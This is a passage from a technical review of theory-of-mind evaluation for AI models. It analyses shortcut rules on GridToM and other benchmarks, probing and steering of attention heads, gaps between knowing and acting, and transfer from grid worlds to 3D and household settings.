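Even a model that perceives a grid scene perfectly may answer a belief question without working out what anyone believes. Simple scenes make this easier. The two scenes in a GridToM pair differ mainly in the state of the yellow agent's door, so a model that uses only this cue can get every answer right. A single cue is less likely to match the right answer every time in a film of two people in a kitchen, where the answer might depend on where someone was looking, what blocked their view and what they could hear. But having few cues also lets researchers list the rules that would pass the test and work out what each would score.

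### The argument of *Mind the Gap*

A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on a test without representing another agent's mental state. In *Mind the Gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) argue that shortcuts could explain many of the apparent successes of trained agents.

1. No task draws on theory of mind and nothing else, so researchers can't train a network for it directly. They choose tasks that seem to them to require it.
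2. Training rewards only the score. If a simpler rule earns the same score, the network can learn that rule.
3. Networks often do this in other fields. An image classifier, for example, may recognise an object by its usual background.
4. The tasks in theory-of-mind research are narrow enough for simpler rules to work.

A high score is weak evidence that a network represents minds, because the network may have used a shortcut. Aru and colleagues suggest a possible shortcut for each of five kinds of task, but they do not claim that any agent used one.

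The main example in *Mind the Gap* is the competitive feeding task, in which an agent should take food only if a dominant agent cannot see it. Three of the paper's four authors had worked on that experiment. With no obstacles in the grid, geometry alone determines whether the dominant can see the food. If the dominant faces east in column *d*, it sees food in column *f* whenever *f* ≥ *d*. The learning agent can get the answer by comparing these two numbers, with a similar comparison for each of the other three directions, without representing the dominant's view.

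In an empty grid, however, this comparison fully determines what the dominant can see. The supposed shortcut and genuine perspective taking therefore give the same answer in every scene, and no score on this task could distinguish them. Adding a wall between the dominant and the food would, because an agent using the comparison would still treat the food as visible, while one that tracked the dominant's line of sight would treat it as hidden and take it.

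Aru and colleagues similarly suggest that positions and distances might be enough to predict the agent's path in ToMnet's false-belief test. They point out that nobody teaches children theory of mind by repeating the Sally-Anne test, so the test samples an ability that children acquired elsewhere. They recommend training agents in open-ended worlds with many different tasks and examining the inside of the networks. Complexity alone would not solve the problem, because even the card game Hanabi has statistical regularities that an agent could exploit. People also use shortcuts, especially when they are busy with something else, so a machine that uses one is not necessarily unlike a person.

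### What randomisation can remove

Ma and colleagues cite this argument when they caution that randomised grids can still contain shortcuts. But they expect fewer shortcuts than in written tests, many of which are made by filling in a few templates, so a word's position can reveal the answer.

Randomising a feature breaks its connection with the answer, but it doesn't remove regularities in the plot. In the belief task that Ma and colleagues built, Green always starts by putting the ball in Room 2, and every episode ends in a false belief, so the right answer is always the map with the ball in Room 2. A program that chose the ball's original room would score 100% on both first-order and second-order questions, however much the floor plan varied. True-belief controls, which GridToM includes, would have exposed this program.

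### Four rules on GridToM

The table shows what four simple rules would score on GridToM's first-order question, which asks where yellow believes white is. The rows below them give three of the results that Li and colleagues report for models that received only the captions. All figures are percentages. The last column is the share of pairs with both answers wrong, calculated as 100 − true belief − false belief + Both.

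| Rule or model | True belief | False belief | Both | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always name white's first room | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Always name white's last room | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess separately each time | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Name the last room only if yellow's door stayed open | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 0.0 |
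| Doubao-1.5-pro | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Llama's scores exactly match those of a program that always names the first room, but they don't show why Llama named that room. In the paper's printed example, the first room is also the first one mentioned in the story and the first of the two answer options, so a bias toward either position would produce the same scores.

Mistral's answer changed with the door in 127 of the 500 pairs, always in the right direction, giving it a Both score of 25.4%. In the other pairs it named the same room twice, usually the last one. A model that guessed would have a similar Both score, but it would also get both answers wrong in about a quarter of the pairs, which Mistral never did.

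Doubao's perfect score matches the door rule, but an even simpler rule would also score 100%. Because the captions state what yellow can see, a program could search for the words "cannot see", name the first room if it found them, and name the last room otherwise. It would need no information about doors or about which agent the words describe. Methods that call a language model many times for each question have a related ambiguity. According to *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026), their final answers do not show whether they succeeded through better parsing, better tracking of the world's state or better reasoning about beliefs.

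### Is the door rule a shortcut?

The word search is clearly a shortcut, but the door rule is harder to classify. White changes rooms only once after yellow has entered its own room, and the dataset counts yellow as seeing that move if and only if yellow's door is open. The door rule and the experimenter's belief rule therefore always give the same answer in GridToM.

The door rule is arguably a minimal form of tracking what another agent sees, since the door is the reason yellow missed the move, and a person explaining the right answer would mention it too. But the rule doesn't involve yellow at all, so it would give the same answer if the green room were empty.

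*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) argues that language models pass first-order false-belief stories using general mechanisms for detecting divergence rather than ones specific to minds. If so, a model could respond to the right features of the story and still treat Sally's false belief much like an outdated photograph. The study used only three story templates, and the paper cautions that the result may not extend to more complex stories.

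Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) note in *Position* that a model could predict another agent perfectly from a variable that merely correlates with what the agent is considering. They think this has no practical consequence as long as the predictions are right. But the predictions stay right only while the correlation holds. For example, a model that treats a closed door as a sign that an agent can't see into a room could fail in a building with windows.

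### Searching for shortcuts automatically

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, trained a model on Hi-ToM, a collection of stories about nested beliefs. The model scored over 95% on third-order and fourth-order questions but 89.5% on simpler ones, an odd result that led them to look for shortcuts. They found that the answer is nearly always where the object was when the first person named in the question left the scene. To answer where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are, a program needs only to find where the beans were when Nathan left. This rule scores 95% overall and 99% on the third-order and fourth-order questions.

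They then developed a general procedure:

1. Give a language model a small, varied sample of questions with their answers and ask it to suggest shortcut rules.
2. Turn each rule into a simple program and run it on other questions from the same dataset.
3. Accept the rule as a plausible shortcut if it beats the baseline by at least 20 percentage points and the difference is statistically significant. The baseline is random guessing or always giving the most common answer, whichever scores higher.

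Zhong and colleagues also measured how strongly superficial features, such as the length of an answer option, indicate the right answer. They flagged four of the eight datasets they examined: Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi. Three rules, including one that names the container mentioned last, are enough to answer 91% of ExploreToM's questions. In one type of FANToM question, any option containing "does not provide" is wrong.

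The evidence against ToMi is weaker. Two simple rules reach 75% on it. One names the final container when the question contains "really" or "now", and the other names the first container when the question mentions the beginning. But those are reality and memory questions, and the rules answer them as intended. The result does show that a high overall score on ToMi is weak evidence of reasoning about beliefs.

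GridToM was not among the eight datasets, but the procedure would presumably flag it, since the door rule scores 100% and guessing scores 50%. However, a program that applied the experimenter's belief rule would also score 100%. The procedure tests whether a short program can answer the questions, and in a grid with stipulated beliefs one always can, because the answers themselves come from a short rule. Someone still has to judge whether a given program leaves out the agent's perspective.

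Zhong and colleagues also studied what models learn from each kind of data. They trained models on whole datasets that had passed the audit, rather than removing individual questions, and compared the results with training on ExploreToM. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. One version learned from the correct answers alone, while the other used reinforcement learning and wrote out its reasoning before each answer.

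| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | Trained on answers | Reinforcement learning with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM (flagged) | ExploreToM | 62.0 | 95.8 | 94.3 |
| ExploreToM (flagged) | Hi-ToM | 43.6 | 34.2 | 35.3 |
| OpenToM (passed) | OpenToM | 46.4 | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| OpenToM (passed) | ToMATO | 67.5 | 56.8 | 70.4 |
| OpenToM (passed) | ExploreToM | 62.0 | 63.5 | 71.0 |

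Training on the flagged dataset gave the model excellent scores on that dataset but made it worse on another. Training on OpenToM carried over to two other datasets, but only with reinforcement learning. The version trained on answers alone lost more than ten points on ToMATO, so data without known shortcuts was not enough to make the training carry over.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shortcuts, because the datasets also differ in their stories and questions. Hi-ToM has a shortcut of its own, so part of the drop there may come from the model applying ExploreToM's rules where a different rule works. A grid generator would allow a cleaner experiment. Researchers could train one copy of a model on scenes that all end in a false belief and another on an equal mix of true and false beliefs, then test both on the same new scenes.

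Zhong and colleagues also changed a word or two in each story so that the right answer flipped, for example from "like" to "dislike". On OpenToM, the score of the version trained on answers fell from 83.1% to 66.0%, and that of the reinforcement-learning version fell from 89.1% to 81.2%. They found intention questions much less prone to shortcuts than questions that require only tracking events, which include most belief questions. Shortcuts are therefore a particular concern in grid worlds, where beliefs about location are the easiest mental states to test.

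### Scenes that separate the explanations

The altered stories work like GridToM's matched pairs. Such pairs expose any rule that always gives the same answer, but they cannot tell apart two rules whose answers both change with the state of the door. Separating them requires scenes in which the state of the door and what the yellow agent sees lead to different answers.

| Change to the GridToM scene | Answer by the door rule | Yellow's belief by the experimenter's rule |
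|---|---|---|
| Yellow's door is closed, but a window shows the corridor | first room | last room |
| Yellow's door is open, but a screen hides the corridor | last room | first room |
| Yellow closes its door just after white has entered its last room | first room | last room |
| White visits three rooms, and yellow closes its door after white enters the second | first room | second room |

The door rule fails in all four scenes. None of them is hard to build; a window, for example, is a wall tile that lets sight through. The prompt would have to describe what windows and screens do but not what yellow can see, because a caption containing "cannot see" would let a model pass by word search again.

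A false-belief scene in GridToM always has one more closed door than its true-belief partner, so a model could pass by counting closed doors, regardless of whose they are. To control for this, the experimenter could add a room that nobody uses and close its door only in the true-belief version, so that both versions have the same number of closed doors.

Unfamiliar layouts matter most for systems that train on the grid. GridToM has 24 basic scenes for each of its 27 floor plans, so randomly dividing the scenes into training and test sets would put nearly every floor plan in both. Experimenters should instead reserve whole floor plans for the test. A new floor plan only shows whether the system memorised the old ones, however. Testing whether it learned the right rule requires new kinds of events, like those on which the networks trained on Standoff failed. Doering and colleagues applied the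 same principle to beliefs in their pedestrian simulation. They trained on eight patterns of belief and tested on two held-out patterns with a different structure, as well as on agents with unfamiliar preferences.

A model that passed all these tests without training on them would need a rule such as "name the room white last entered while yellow had a clear view". Following such a rule means tracking what yellow sees, whatever else the model lacks. Passing would not show that the model distinguishes yellow from a camera in the same spot, but giving the same answer for both would be correct, because the experimenter's rule treats them alike.

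### Answering about a belief and acting on it

All these scenes end with a question, and Riemer and colleagues argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are "broken" because they test only the answers to such questions. They call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to others functional theory of mind. Researchers can usually assume that a person with one ability also has the other, but Riemer and colleagues say that nobody should assume this of language models.

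They measure literal theory of mind by how often a model predicts its partner's action correctly. For functional theory of mind they use regret, the reward a model misses by not playing as well as possible against that partner:

regret = Σ*ₜ* (best possible reward at step *t* − reward received at step *t*)

Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1, so random play has an average regret of 1 per round. Llama-2-70B predicted 96.8% of the opponent's moves, yet its average regret was 0.97. If it had played the best reply to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05.

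A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 showed the reverse. It played well, with a regret of 0.07, but predicted only 63.7% of the moves. Answering questions about a partner and playing well against it are therefore separate measurements, at least for these models, which date from 2023 to early 2025.

Some of the regret has causes other than poor theory of mind. When Riemer and colleagues told Llama-3-70B what its opponent was about to do, the model's regret was still 0.24, nearly three times that of a simple program that learned the game from scratch. Choosing a reply to a known move requires no inference about the opponent's mind, so having to act adds demands unrelated to theory of mind, just as pictures and captions do. Riemer and colleagues also accept that literal theory of mind is enough when a system only supplies information and a person makes the decisions.

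The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "knowing-doing gap". Juneja and colleagues look for it in simulated households. They control for the added load by running each task with every agent's private information revealed to all, and keeping only the tasks in which the agents then succeed. The models scored 0.0% on completing the hard tasks, but that score counts only tasks that a model completed in all three attempts. Averaged over single attempts, the models completed about 5% of the hard tasks and scored 45.0% on belief questions.

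The gap also depends on how the researchers chose the tasks. The program that generated the tasks worked from examples, and models had failed 90% of the examples used for the hard tasks and 80% of those used for the standard tasks. On the standard tasks, the models averaged about 19% on both task completion and belief questions, and Gemini-Flash completed 42.5% of the tasks but answered only 27.5% of the belief questions correctly. Three of the models had incomplete runs, which count as failures. These results support measuring both abilities, but they don't show that models generally know more than they can use.

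A grid world can test both abilities in the same scene. *MindZero* already uses one grid both to ask a model about a person's goal and to have it help that person. For beliefs, GridToM would need only a small addition. Suppose yellow has a key for white and leaves its room at the end to deliver it. The model controls a third agent that needs to meet yellow on the way and has time to reach only one room. It should wait outside white's first room if yellow missed white's move, and outside white's last room if yellow saw it. If yellow misses the move in half the scenes, an agent that always goes to white's actual location will fail in that half. To check for extraneous load, the experimenter can tell the model which room yellow will go to and see whether its agent gets there.

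This task would show whether the model can use a belief, but it wouldn't rule out shortcuts. The third agent could wait outside the first room whenever yellow's door is closed. The agent in the competitive feeding task also had to act, and it could have succeeded by comparing two columns. An acting test therefore needs the same windows, screens and irrelevant doors as a question-answering test.

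## Using paired grid scenes to look inside models

A model's answers and actions don't show how it arrived at them, so some researchers look for signs of belief tracking in its internal activations. This work needs pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect, because any other difference could explain a change in the activations. Researchers can easily make such pairs in grid worlds. GridToM's matched scenes differ only in whether the yellow agent's door is open when the white agent moves. The dataset also includes each agent's own view, so researchers can compare how a model responds to different perspectives on the same events.

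A small grid also keeps the number of situations manageable. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses probes to estimate a language-model agent's beliefs in a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door, a task with only 142 possible states. These are the agent's own beliefs, and no other agent is present. Li and colleagues' study is still the main grid study of beliefs about another agent.

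### Training a probe on every attention head

The models in these studies are transformers, which process text and images as a sequence of small pieces called tokens. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer has many heads working in parallel, and a head's output at a given token is a list of numbers called its activation.

Li and colleagues studied two open models, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They trained the probes on 111 of the 148 basic scenes left over from the main test and validated them on the other 37. Each example combines a scene with a statement such as "The white agent is now in the purple room." The positive and negative examples for the first-order question differ in two ways.

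| Scene | Positive example | Negative example |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow's door open (true belief) | Whole-map video with the correct statement, "purple room" | The same video with the incorrect statement, "red room" |
| Yellow's door closed (false belief) | Yellow's own view, with everything beyond the door masked | The whole-map view |

The open-door pairs are meant to find attention heads that respond to a correct belief. The closed-door pairs are meant to find heads that separate the yellow agent's perspective from the omniscient one. For second-order beliefs, Li and colleagues contrasted only correct and incorrect statements.

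They fed each example to the model and recorded every head's activation *x* at the last token. For each head they then trained a separate probe, which estimates the probability that the example is positive:

*f*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*x* · *θ* + *b*)))

Training sets the weights *θ* and the constant *b*. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations, and moving *x* in that direction raises the probe's confidence that the example is positive.

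Li and colleagues ranked the heads by their probes' accuracy on the validation scenes and selected the best *K*. While the model answered test questions, they changed the output of each selected head:

*x*′ = *x* + *ασθ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the head's activations along *θ*, and *α* sets the strength of the shift. The model's weights don't change, and the shift is the same for every scene.

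In LLaVA, accurate heads appeared only from the middle layers onward. In one of them, head 15 of layer 28, the examples formed four separate clusters, one for each combination of door state (open or closed) and belief (correct or incorrect). Straight boundaries could separate the clusters for both yellow's perspective and the omniscient one, but not in insensitive heads. However, another plot of the same head shows true and false examples partly overlapping. Li and colleagues conclude that the models form internal representations of what different agents believe.

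### How much the shift improved the answers

The Both score rose in every condition. On first-order questions with video and captions, LLaVA's score rose from 0.8% to 22.0% and Qwen2-VL's from 23.6% to 31.2%. LLaVA's score was still below the 25% expected from independent coin flips, and Qwen2-VL's was only slightly above it.

Comparing LLaVA with a coin flip slightly understates LLaVA's performance, because a coin flip would also get both answers wrong more often. The last column of the table gives the share of pairs with both answers wrong, calculated from the published scores in the same way as for the four simple rules. All figures are percentages, given before and after the shift.

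| Model and input | True belief | False belief | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, video and text | 53.2 → 63.8 | 42.8 → 51.6 | 0.8 → 22.0 | 4.8 → 6.6 |
| LLaVA, video | 50.8 → 54.4 | 48.2 → 51.2 | 0.4 → 16.4 | 1.4 → 10.8 |
| Qwen2-VL, video and text | 26.6 → 60.4 | 97.0 → 97.4 | 23.6 → 31.2 | 0.0 → −26.6 |
| Qwen2-VL, video | 52.2 → 53.8 | 48.6 → 52.2 | 5.2 → 18.6 | 4.4 → 12.6 |

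With captions, the shifted LLaVA changed its answer when the door changed in 28.6% of pairs, about three times as often in the right direction as in the wrong one. This was an improvement on the unshifted model, which hardly responded to the door.

The gains from video alone are much less impressive. LLaVA's answer now changed with the door in 136 of the 500 pairs; it was right both times in 82 of them and wrong both times in 54. Much of the rise in its Both score therefore came from its answers becoming more variable. The open door made LLaVA only 5.6 percentage points more likely to name white's final room, and Qwen2-VL only 6.0 points. Differences this small could partly reflect the choice of *K* and *α* if the researchers picked the settings that did best on the test scenes.

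Qwen2-VL's scores with captions can't all be right. If a model answers 60.4% of true-belief items and 97.4% of false-belief items correctly, it must get both right in at least 60.4 + 97.4 − 100 = 57.8% of pairs, but the published figure is 31.2%. The printed gains match the printed scores, so the cause is probably not a typo in one digit. The three scores may come from different settings of *K* and *α*. Until someone reruns the experiment, we can't tell whether Qwen2-VL's improvement is small or large.

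On second-order questions with video and captions, the Both score rose from 0.2% to 10.2% for LLaVA and from 15.4% to 24.2% for Qwen2-VL. Some of the printed second-order answers appear to be wrong, which makes these gains harder to interpret.

### What the probe might be reading

A probe shows that some difference between the examples can be read from the activations, and the researcher decides what to call it. In GridToM, several differences correlate with the yellow agent's belief.

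The state of the door and the caption's phrase "cannot see" both distinguish closed-door scenes from open-door ones, so either could produce the gap between the open-door and closed-door clusters. In the closed-door pairs, only the positive example has a masked region, and a head that responds to the mask would separate the two examples. In the open-door pairs, both examples have the same video and caption, but the correct statement is also true of the world, so a head would only need to detect whether the statement fits the video. Together these cues could produce all four clusters without any representation of what yellow believes.

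A probe might even need only one cue to tell the examples apart. Suppose the negative closed-door example keeps the statement that white is in the red room. The statement fits yellow's masked view, which last shows white entering that room, but not the whole-map video, which shows white moving to the purple room. A probe that checked the statement against the video would then label every example correctly. The model doesn't have to work out what yellow missed in the masked videos, because the experimenter has already removed it, but it does have to for the test questions, which use the whole-map video.

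*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) gives a mathematical reason to take such cues seriously. Even when the intended feature is enough to separate the examples, a linear probe can often separate them by a wider margin if it also uses a correlated feature. Since standard training may lead to the wider margin, GridToM's probes could rely partly on doors or masks even if the heads do contain information about belief.

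Luck can also make a head look informative. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

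*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that linear probes, the kind used in GridToM, tend to have high selectivity, which makes it less likely that their accuracy comes from memorizing labels. Choosing the best of LLaVA's 1,024 heads can still inflate accuracy, however. If each of the 37 validation scenes supplied four examples and no head carried useful information, the best head would probably still reach about 63% by chance. Repeating the selection with shuffled labels would show how far the real heads exceed that level.

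### What the shift and the household data add

The shift changes the model's answers, so it provides evidence that a probe alone can't. Li and colleagues added the same numbers to the activations in every scene. If this had merely pushed LLaVA towards naming white's first room, its false-belief score would have risen and its true-belief score would have fallen. Both scores rose, so the shift must have made the model respond more to something that differs between the scenes.

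With captions, that something could be either the words "cannot see" or the door. The smaller effect with video alone suggests the captions mattered a lot. Li and colleagues also tried the direction for the omniscient perspective and found a weaker effect, as they had expected. Their results table doesn't include a random direction of the same size, which would show how much any disturbance to these heads changes the scores.

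Li and colleagues also trained probes on MMToM-QA, a dataset of simulated household videos, and again found both sensitive and insensitive heads. Because MMToM-QA has no matched pairs of videos, they selected true-belief and false-belief samples by hand and could contrast them only in text. This shows that probes can work without coloured doors, but these were new probes trained on new examples and may rely on a different cue. Li and colleagues did not shift activations on this dataset, so nobody knows whether the information these probes found affects the model's answers.

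The same group added the missing controls in a later study of first-person video, *Video-Only ToM*. On belief questions, LLaVA scored 38.9% without a shift, 39.2% with a random one, 45.3% with the learned one and 20.6% when the researchers reversed it. The direction therefore matters, but it may not be specific to belief. The researchers derived it partly from the contrast between correct and incorrect answers and partly from that between clear videos and videos altered to mislead the model. A direction that made the model attend more closely to the video and favour correct answers of any kind would produce the same pattern.

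### How models encode beliefs in stories

Most research on how language models encode characters' beliefs uses short texts. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) introduced the method that GridToM adapts. In one of its stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or misses it. Either way, the model reads the full story and then a statement about the milk. When Noor misses the swap, a statement that matches her belief is false, so a probe for her belief can't succeed just by detecting true statements.

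In Mistral-7B, many attention heads encoded the reader's view. Most predicted the character's belief no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Zhu and colleagues then shifted the activations in several directions.

| Shift in Mistral-7B | Both score |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Random direction | 32% |
| Towards "the character believes this" | 29% |
| Away from "this is true" | 41% |
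| Towards "the character believes this, but it is false" | 58% |

The probe could decode the character's belief, but shifting the model's activations along the probe's direction did not improve the score. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the model's stronger representation of the true situation outweighed the change. Decodable information can also go unused, as it did in the competitive feeding agents that failed to learn their task.

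*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, July 2026) distinguishes more sharply between what a probe can read and what the model uses. The researchers gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." At the colour word, a probe could tell with perfect accuracy whether the colour belonged to the belief or to reality, and shuffling the labels brought its accuracy close to chance. But when the researchers replaced the part of the activations there that controls the colour in the answer, answers about reality changed almost as much as answers about Anna's belief. Relying on the probe alone would have led them to the wrong place, because a separate set of activations at the end of the question determined whether the model answered with the belief or with reality. Removing the belief part of that set from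 OLMo-2-7B cut its correct answers about beliefs from 95.6% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced more of the computation by copying activations between paired stories. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. The answer to the question is "coffee", the drink mentioned second. In the paired story, the drinks are different and the answer is "tea", the drink mentioned first. The researchers copied the activations at the last token from the paired story into the original. Copying them at layers 34 to 52 of Llama-3-70B changed the answer to "beer", which is not the answer to either story. Copying them after layer 56 changed it to "tea". The middle layers therefore carried an instruction to fetch the first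 drink, and the later layers carried the drink itself.

Prakash and colleagues also varied a sentence stating whether one character could observe the other, which has the same function as yellow's door. Copying the activations for "can observe" into a story that said "cannot observe" changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink the character would have seen. Each experiment used 80 pairs that the model already answered correctly, so the results describe only how the model succeeds.

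*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* argues for general mechanisms by comparing stories about beliefs with stories about photographs and with short Python programs. A copied list in Python keeps its old values when the original changes, much as Sally keeps her old belief, while a second name for the same list shows the new values. In Qwen2.5-14B, largely the same heads responded to all three kinds of mismatch. The researchers shifted 22 of these heads along directions taken from each kind of material and measured how much the model's relative preference between the two possible answers to belief questions changed. The preference moved by 20.9 points on the model's internal scale with directions from belief stories, 23.2 with those from photograph stories, and 15.6 with those from Python code. Shuffling the directions among the heads reduced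 the effect to at most 1 point.

The direction derived from beliefs transferred only partly to the other tasks. It had 68% of the effect of the photographs' own direction on photograph questions, and 36% of the effect of the code's own direction on code. The study does not rule out other mechanisms that serve only beliefs. But it seriously weakens the case for calling a GridToM probe a belief detector, because a head that registers any outdated record would give the probe the same signal.

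### Experiments that would settle the question in a grid

None of these text studies used a grid, but their controls would be easy to apply to grid scenes. Each of the following would test one alternative explanation of GridToM's probe results.

| What the probe may be reading | Control | Result that would support this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the door | Test the trained probe on scenes with windows or screens, where the door no longer determines what yellow sees | The probe follows the door |
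| The words "cannot see" | Use captions that describe only movements | Accuracy drops to chance |
| The masked region | Train and test on whole-map videos only | Accuracy drops to chance |
| Whether the statement fits the video | Show the whole map with yellow's door closed, and try both statements | The probe accepts "purple room" |
| Any outdated record | Replace yellow with a camera | The probe works equally well |
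| Chance differences among heads | Shuffle the labels and select the best heads again | The new heads look almost as accurate |

Rewording the captions would be a useful further check. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models' representations of the omniscient view are fairly stable, but their representations of other people's beliefs change with prompt variations that should not matter.

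The shift needs its own controls, such as random and reversed directions. Researchers could also apply the shift while asking the model which room white entered last. If those answers changed too, the shift would be altering the model's record of the scene, either along with or instead of its record of yellow's belief.

The most informative experiment would copy activations between two scenes with different colours, as Prakash and colleagues did with drinks. In the original scene, white moves from the red room to the purple room while yellow's door is open, so the answer is purple. In the paired scene, white moves from a blue room to a green one while yellow's door is closed, so the answer is blue. The researcher copies activations from the paired scene into the original and lets the model name any colour. If the output is "blue", the activations carried the finished answer. If it is "red",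 they carried the information that yellow's record is out of date, and the model applied it to the original scene's rooms.

An answer of "red" could also mean that the activations carried only the state of the door. To separate the two explanations, the researcher would add a window to the paired scene so that yellow sees white move despite the closed door. The answer would still change to "red" if the activations carried the state of the door, but would stay "purple" if they carried what yellow saw. The experiment requires a model that already answers such scenes correctly, which neither LLaVA nor Qwen2-VL did reliably.

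## Whether grid-world results carry over to richer settings

A grid-world result could carry over to richer settings in three ways. A model that infers beliefs better than another in a grid might also do so from a video of a kitchen. A model might make the same kind of mistake in both settings, such as confusing what an agent knows with what is true. Or a method developed in a grid might also work in a household. Evidence for one of these does not establish the others, since a method can work in both settings even if they rank models differently.

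### Moving a trained agent from 2D to 3D

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues directly tested whether training in Minigrid transfers to Miniworld, its sister library for building 3D rooms. In Miniworld, the agent has nearly the same actions but sees a small picture from its own viewpoint. They built a matching task in each library, where the agent has to follow an instruction such as "go to the blue ball". They trained an agent in Minigrid, copied parts of its network into a new agent, and trained that agent in Miniworld for 200,000 steps.

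They copied up to three parts. The mission encoder turns the instruction into numbers, the actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. To measure the benefit, they compared the area under the new agent's reward curve with that of an agent that started from random weights:

transfer improvement = (area with copied weights − area from scratch) / area from scratch

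The table gives average improvements in percent, with standard deviations in brackets. "Frozen" means the copied weights could not change during the new training.

| Copied parts | Not frozen | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Mission encoder | 0.1 (6.8) | −3.8 (8.4) |
| Actor | −8.9 (14.4) | −4.7 (15.0) |
| Critic | 4.0 (3.2) | 2.8 (2.7) |
| Actor and mission encoder | −20.7 (13.9) | −13.2 (9.6) |
| Critic and mission encoder | 3.2 (2.8) | 0.0 (4.0) |
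| All three | −9.5 (9.2) | −31.0 (16.5) |

Copying the critic helped slightly, but every version that copied the actor did worse on average than starting from scratch. The results varied so much that most of these differences are uncertain. None of the versions copied the part that processes images, so a copied actor had to choose actions from unfamiliar inputs, which may be why copying it hurt performance.

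In a small test, people who practiced in Minigrid first also did no better in Miniworld. Five people played ten episodes of a four-room maze in Minigrid and then ten in Miniworld, while five others played only in Miniworld. The first group's average reward in Miniworld was 0.87, and the second group's was 0.90.

These experiments test navigation by a single agent, which requires no inference about anyone's beliefs or goals. A theory-of-mind version would train an observer such as ToMnet on agents in Minigrid, then have it predict what agents do in the same scenes in Miniworld. The two libraries are similar enough to make this fairly easy, but no such study seems to exist.

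### One method in a grid and a household

*MindZero* comes closer, because it applies one training method to mental-state inference in both kinds of world. A model watches someone act, proposes several hypotheses about that person's mental state, and gives each a probability *qᵢ*. Nobody tells it the right answer. Its reward depends on how well the hypotheses explain the actions:

reward = Σ*ᵢ* *qᵢ* [log P(actions | hypothesis *i*) + log P(hypothesis *i*)] − Σ*ᵢ* *qᵢ* log *qᵢ*

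The last term encourages the model to keep several hypotheses open. Suppose two goals are equally likely beforehand, and the observed moves have probability 0.3 under the first and 0.1 under the second. Committing entirely to the first goal gives a reward of log(0.5 × 0.3), or about −1.90. Giving that goal a probability of 0.75, as Bayes' rule does, raises the reward to about −1.61, the highest possible. The model therefore learns to approximate the result of inverse planning without doing the full calculation each time.

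The grid has 10 × 10 tiles, up to 20 obstacles and eight coloured objects. A simulated person wants to put two of the objects next to each other, and the model answers two-choice questions such as which object the person will pick up. Everything is visible to everyone, so the grid can test whether the model infers goals but not whether it can reason about false beliefs.

The household questions come from *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024), in which a person searches a simulated home for an object. Half of them are about the person's beliefs and half about goals. In both worlds, the model also guides a helper, and the researchers measure how much faster the person finishes:

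speed-up = (time without help / time with help) − 1

The table compares MindZero with general models from late 2025 and with two methods that call a language model many times for each question: ThoughtTracing, which keeps updating a set of hypotheses, and AutoToM, which builds a model of the agent. Scores are percentages, and guessing would score 50%.

| | Grid questions | Household questions | Grid speed-up | Household speed-up |
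|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50.7 | 65.0 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 50.7 | 73.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0 | 67.2 | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.7 | 60.8 | not tested | not tested |
| ThoughtTracing with Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 72.3 | not tested | not tested |
| AutoToM with Gemini 3 Flash | 47.0 | 80.2 | not tested | not tested |
| MindZero, range over base models | above 92 | 72.7 to 77.8 | 23.0 to 24.5 | 4.3 to 19.1 |

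MindZero scored clearly higher on the grid questions. On the household questions, AutoToM with Gemini 3 Flash scored 2.4 points higher than MindZero, but with 600 questions that gap is small enough to be chance, and MindZero needed far less computation. The best household speed-ups were also close, at 19.1% for MindZero and 17.7% for Gemini 3 Flash.

In the grid, MindZero's lead in speed-up is partly due to its prompt, which said that the person always picks up the nearer of the two objects first. The general models were not given this hint. The researchers attribute the zero scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to constantly changing predictions, which made the helper switch direction until the task was over.

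The training method carried over to the household, but it lost much of its advantage there. The researchers trained separate models for the two worlds, so it is unknown whether anything a model learned in the grid would help in a household. The reward in the grid also came from a planner that calculated the probability of each action, while the reward in the household came from a large language model that estimated this probability and judged which goals were plausible.

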